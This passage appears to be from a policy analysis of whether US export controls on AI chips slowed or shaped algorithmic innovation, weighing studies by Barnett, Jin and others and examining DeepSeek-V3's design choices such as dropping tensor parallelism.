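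*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute inventors used in their published experiments for 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each inventor had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods.

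Barnett's figures are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, because the papers leave out failed experiments. Later tests at larger scale often need more compute too. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, he expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s. Frontier training clusters are far larger, so a country with few chips could keep inventing new methods but lack the compute to apply them at the largest scale.

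Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Several were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check with a few training steps. But these tests may need many chips at once. ZeRO, the memory-saving form of data parallelism, was developed on hardware with a peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, equal to about 50 H100s. Software that makes up for slow links is mostly of this kind, so developers can still work on it under a rule that slows links without limiting the number of chips.

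### Did the controls cause the innovations?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the controls influenced Chinese research. It tracks how often developers copied ("forked") public code for language models around major US policy changes. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward compressing models, running them more efficiently and fine-tuning them with fewer changes to the weights.

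Jin and colleagues call this an association and don't claim that the controls caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, so interest in language models would have surged anyway. The areas of research that grew also have little to do with slow links between chips in training, and would appeal to any developer who is short of compute, whatever the reason.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that export controls hindered innovation, and the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But more spending and patents don't necessarily mean better chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that there is little evidence, current or historical, that a performance gap created by controls lasts long. It cites Huawei's chips and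 China's progress in high-bandwidth memory. IFP, by contrast, expected the United States to make about 70 times as much of that memory as China in 2026.

Openness may have helped adaptations spread. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that sharing models and code lets Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Sharing lets one company's solution raise u for many others, but American companies can read the same papers and use the same code.

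Several of DeepSeek's techniques addressed problems that every developer had. Zhao and colleagues write that models' demand for memory grows more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of high-bandwidth memory grows by less than 50%. They give this as a reason for using FP8 and compressing the attention cache, and it applies equally to companies with unrestricted chips. The bandwidth of Nvidia's links had also grown more slowly than its chips' arithmetic speed between the A100 and the H100, before the export controls. Microsoft, which faced no restrictions, published its overlap method Domino in 2024, the same year ByteDance published Flux.

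Most of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 seem to have come from elsewhere. DeepSeek developed five, and Barnett thinks even that share is probably inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. The controls more likely sped up DeepSeek's use of existing ideas, and steered it toward the ones that suited its chips, than produced a new line of research.

DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism is the design choice most likely to be a direct result of the export controls, because DeepSeek attributed it to the H800's slow NVLink. But by the earlier estimate, H100s using tensor parallelism would also have spent a good deal of time waiting, so DeepSeek might have dropped it on unrestricted chips too, though it would have gained less.
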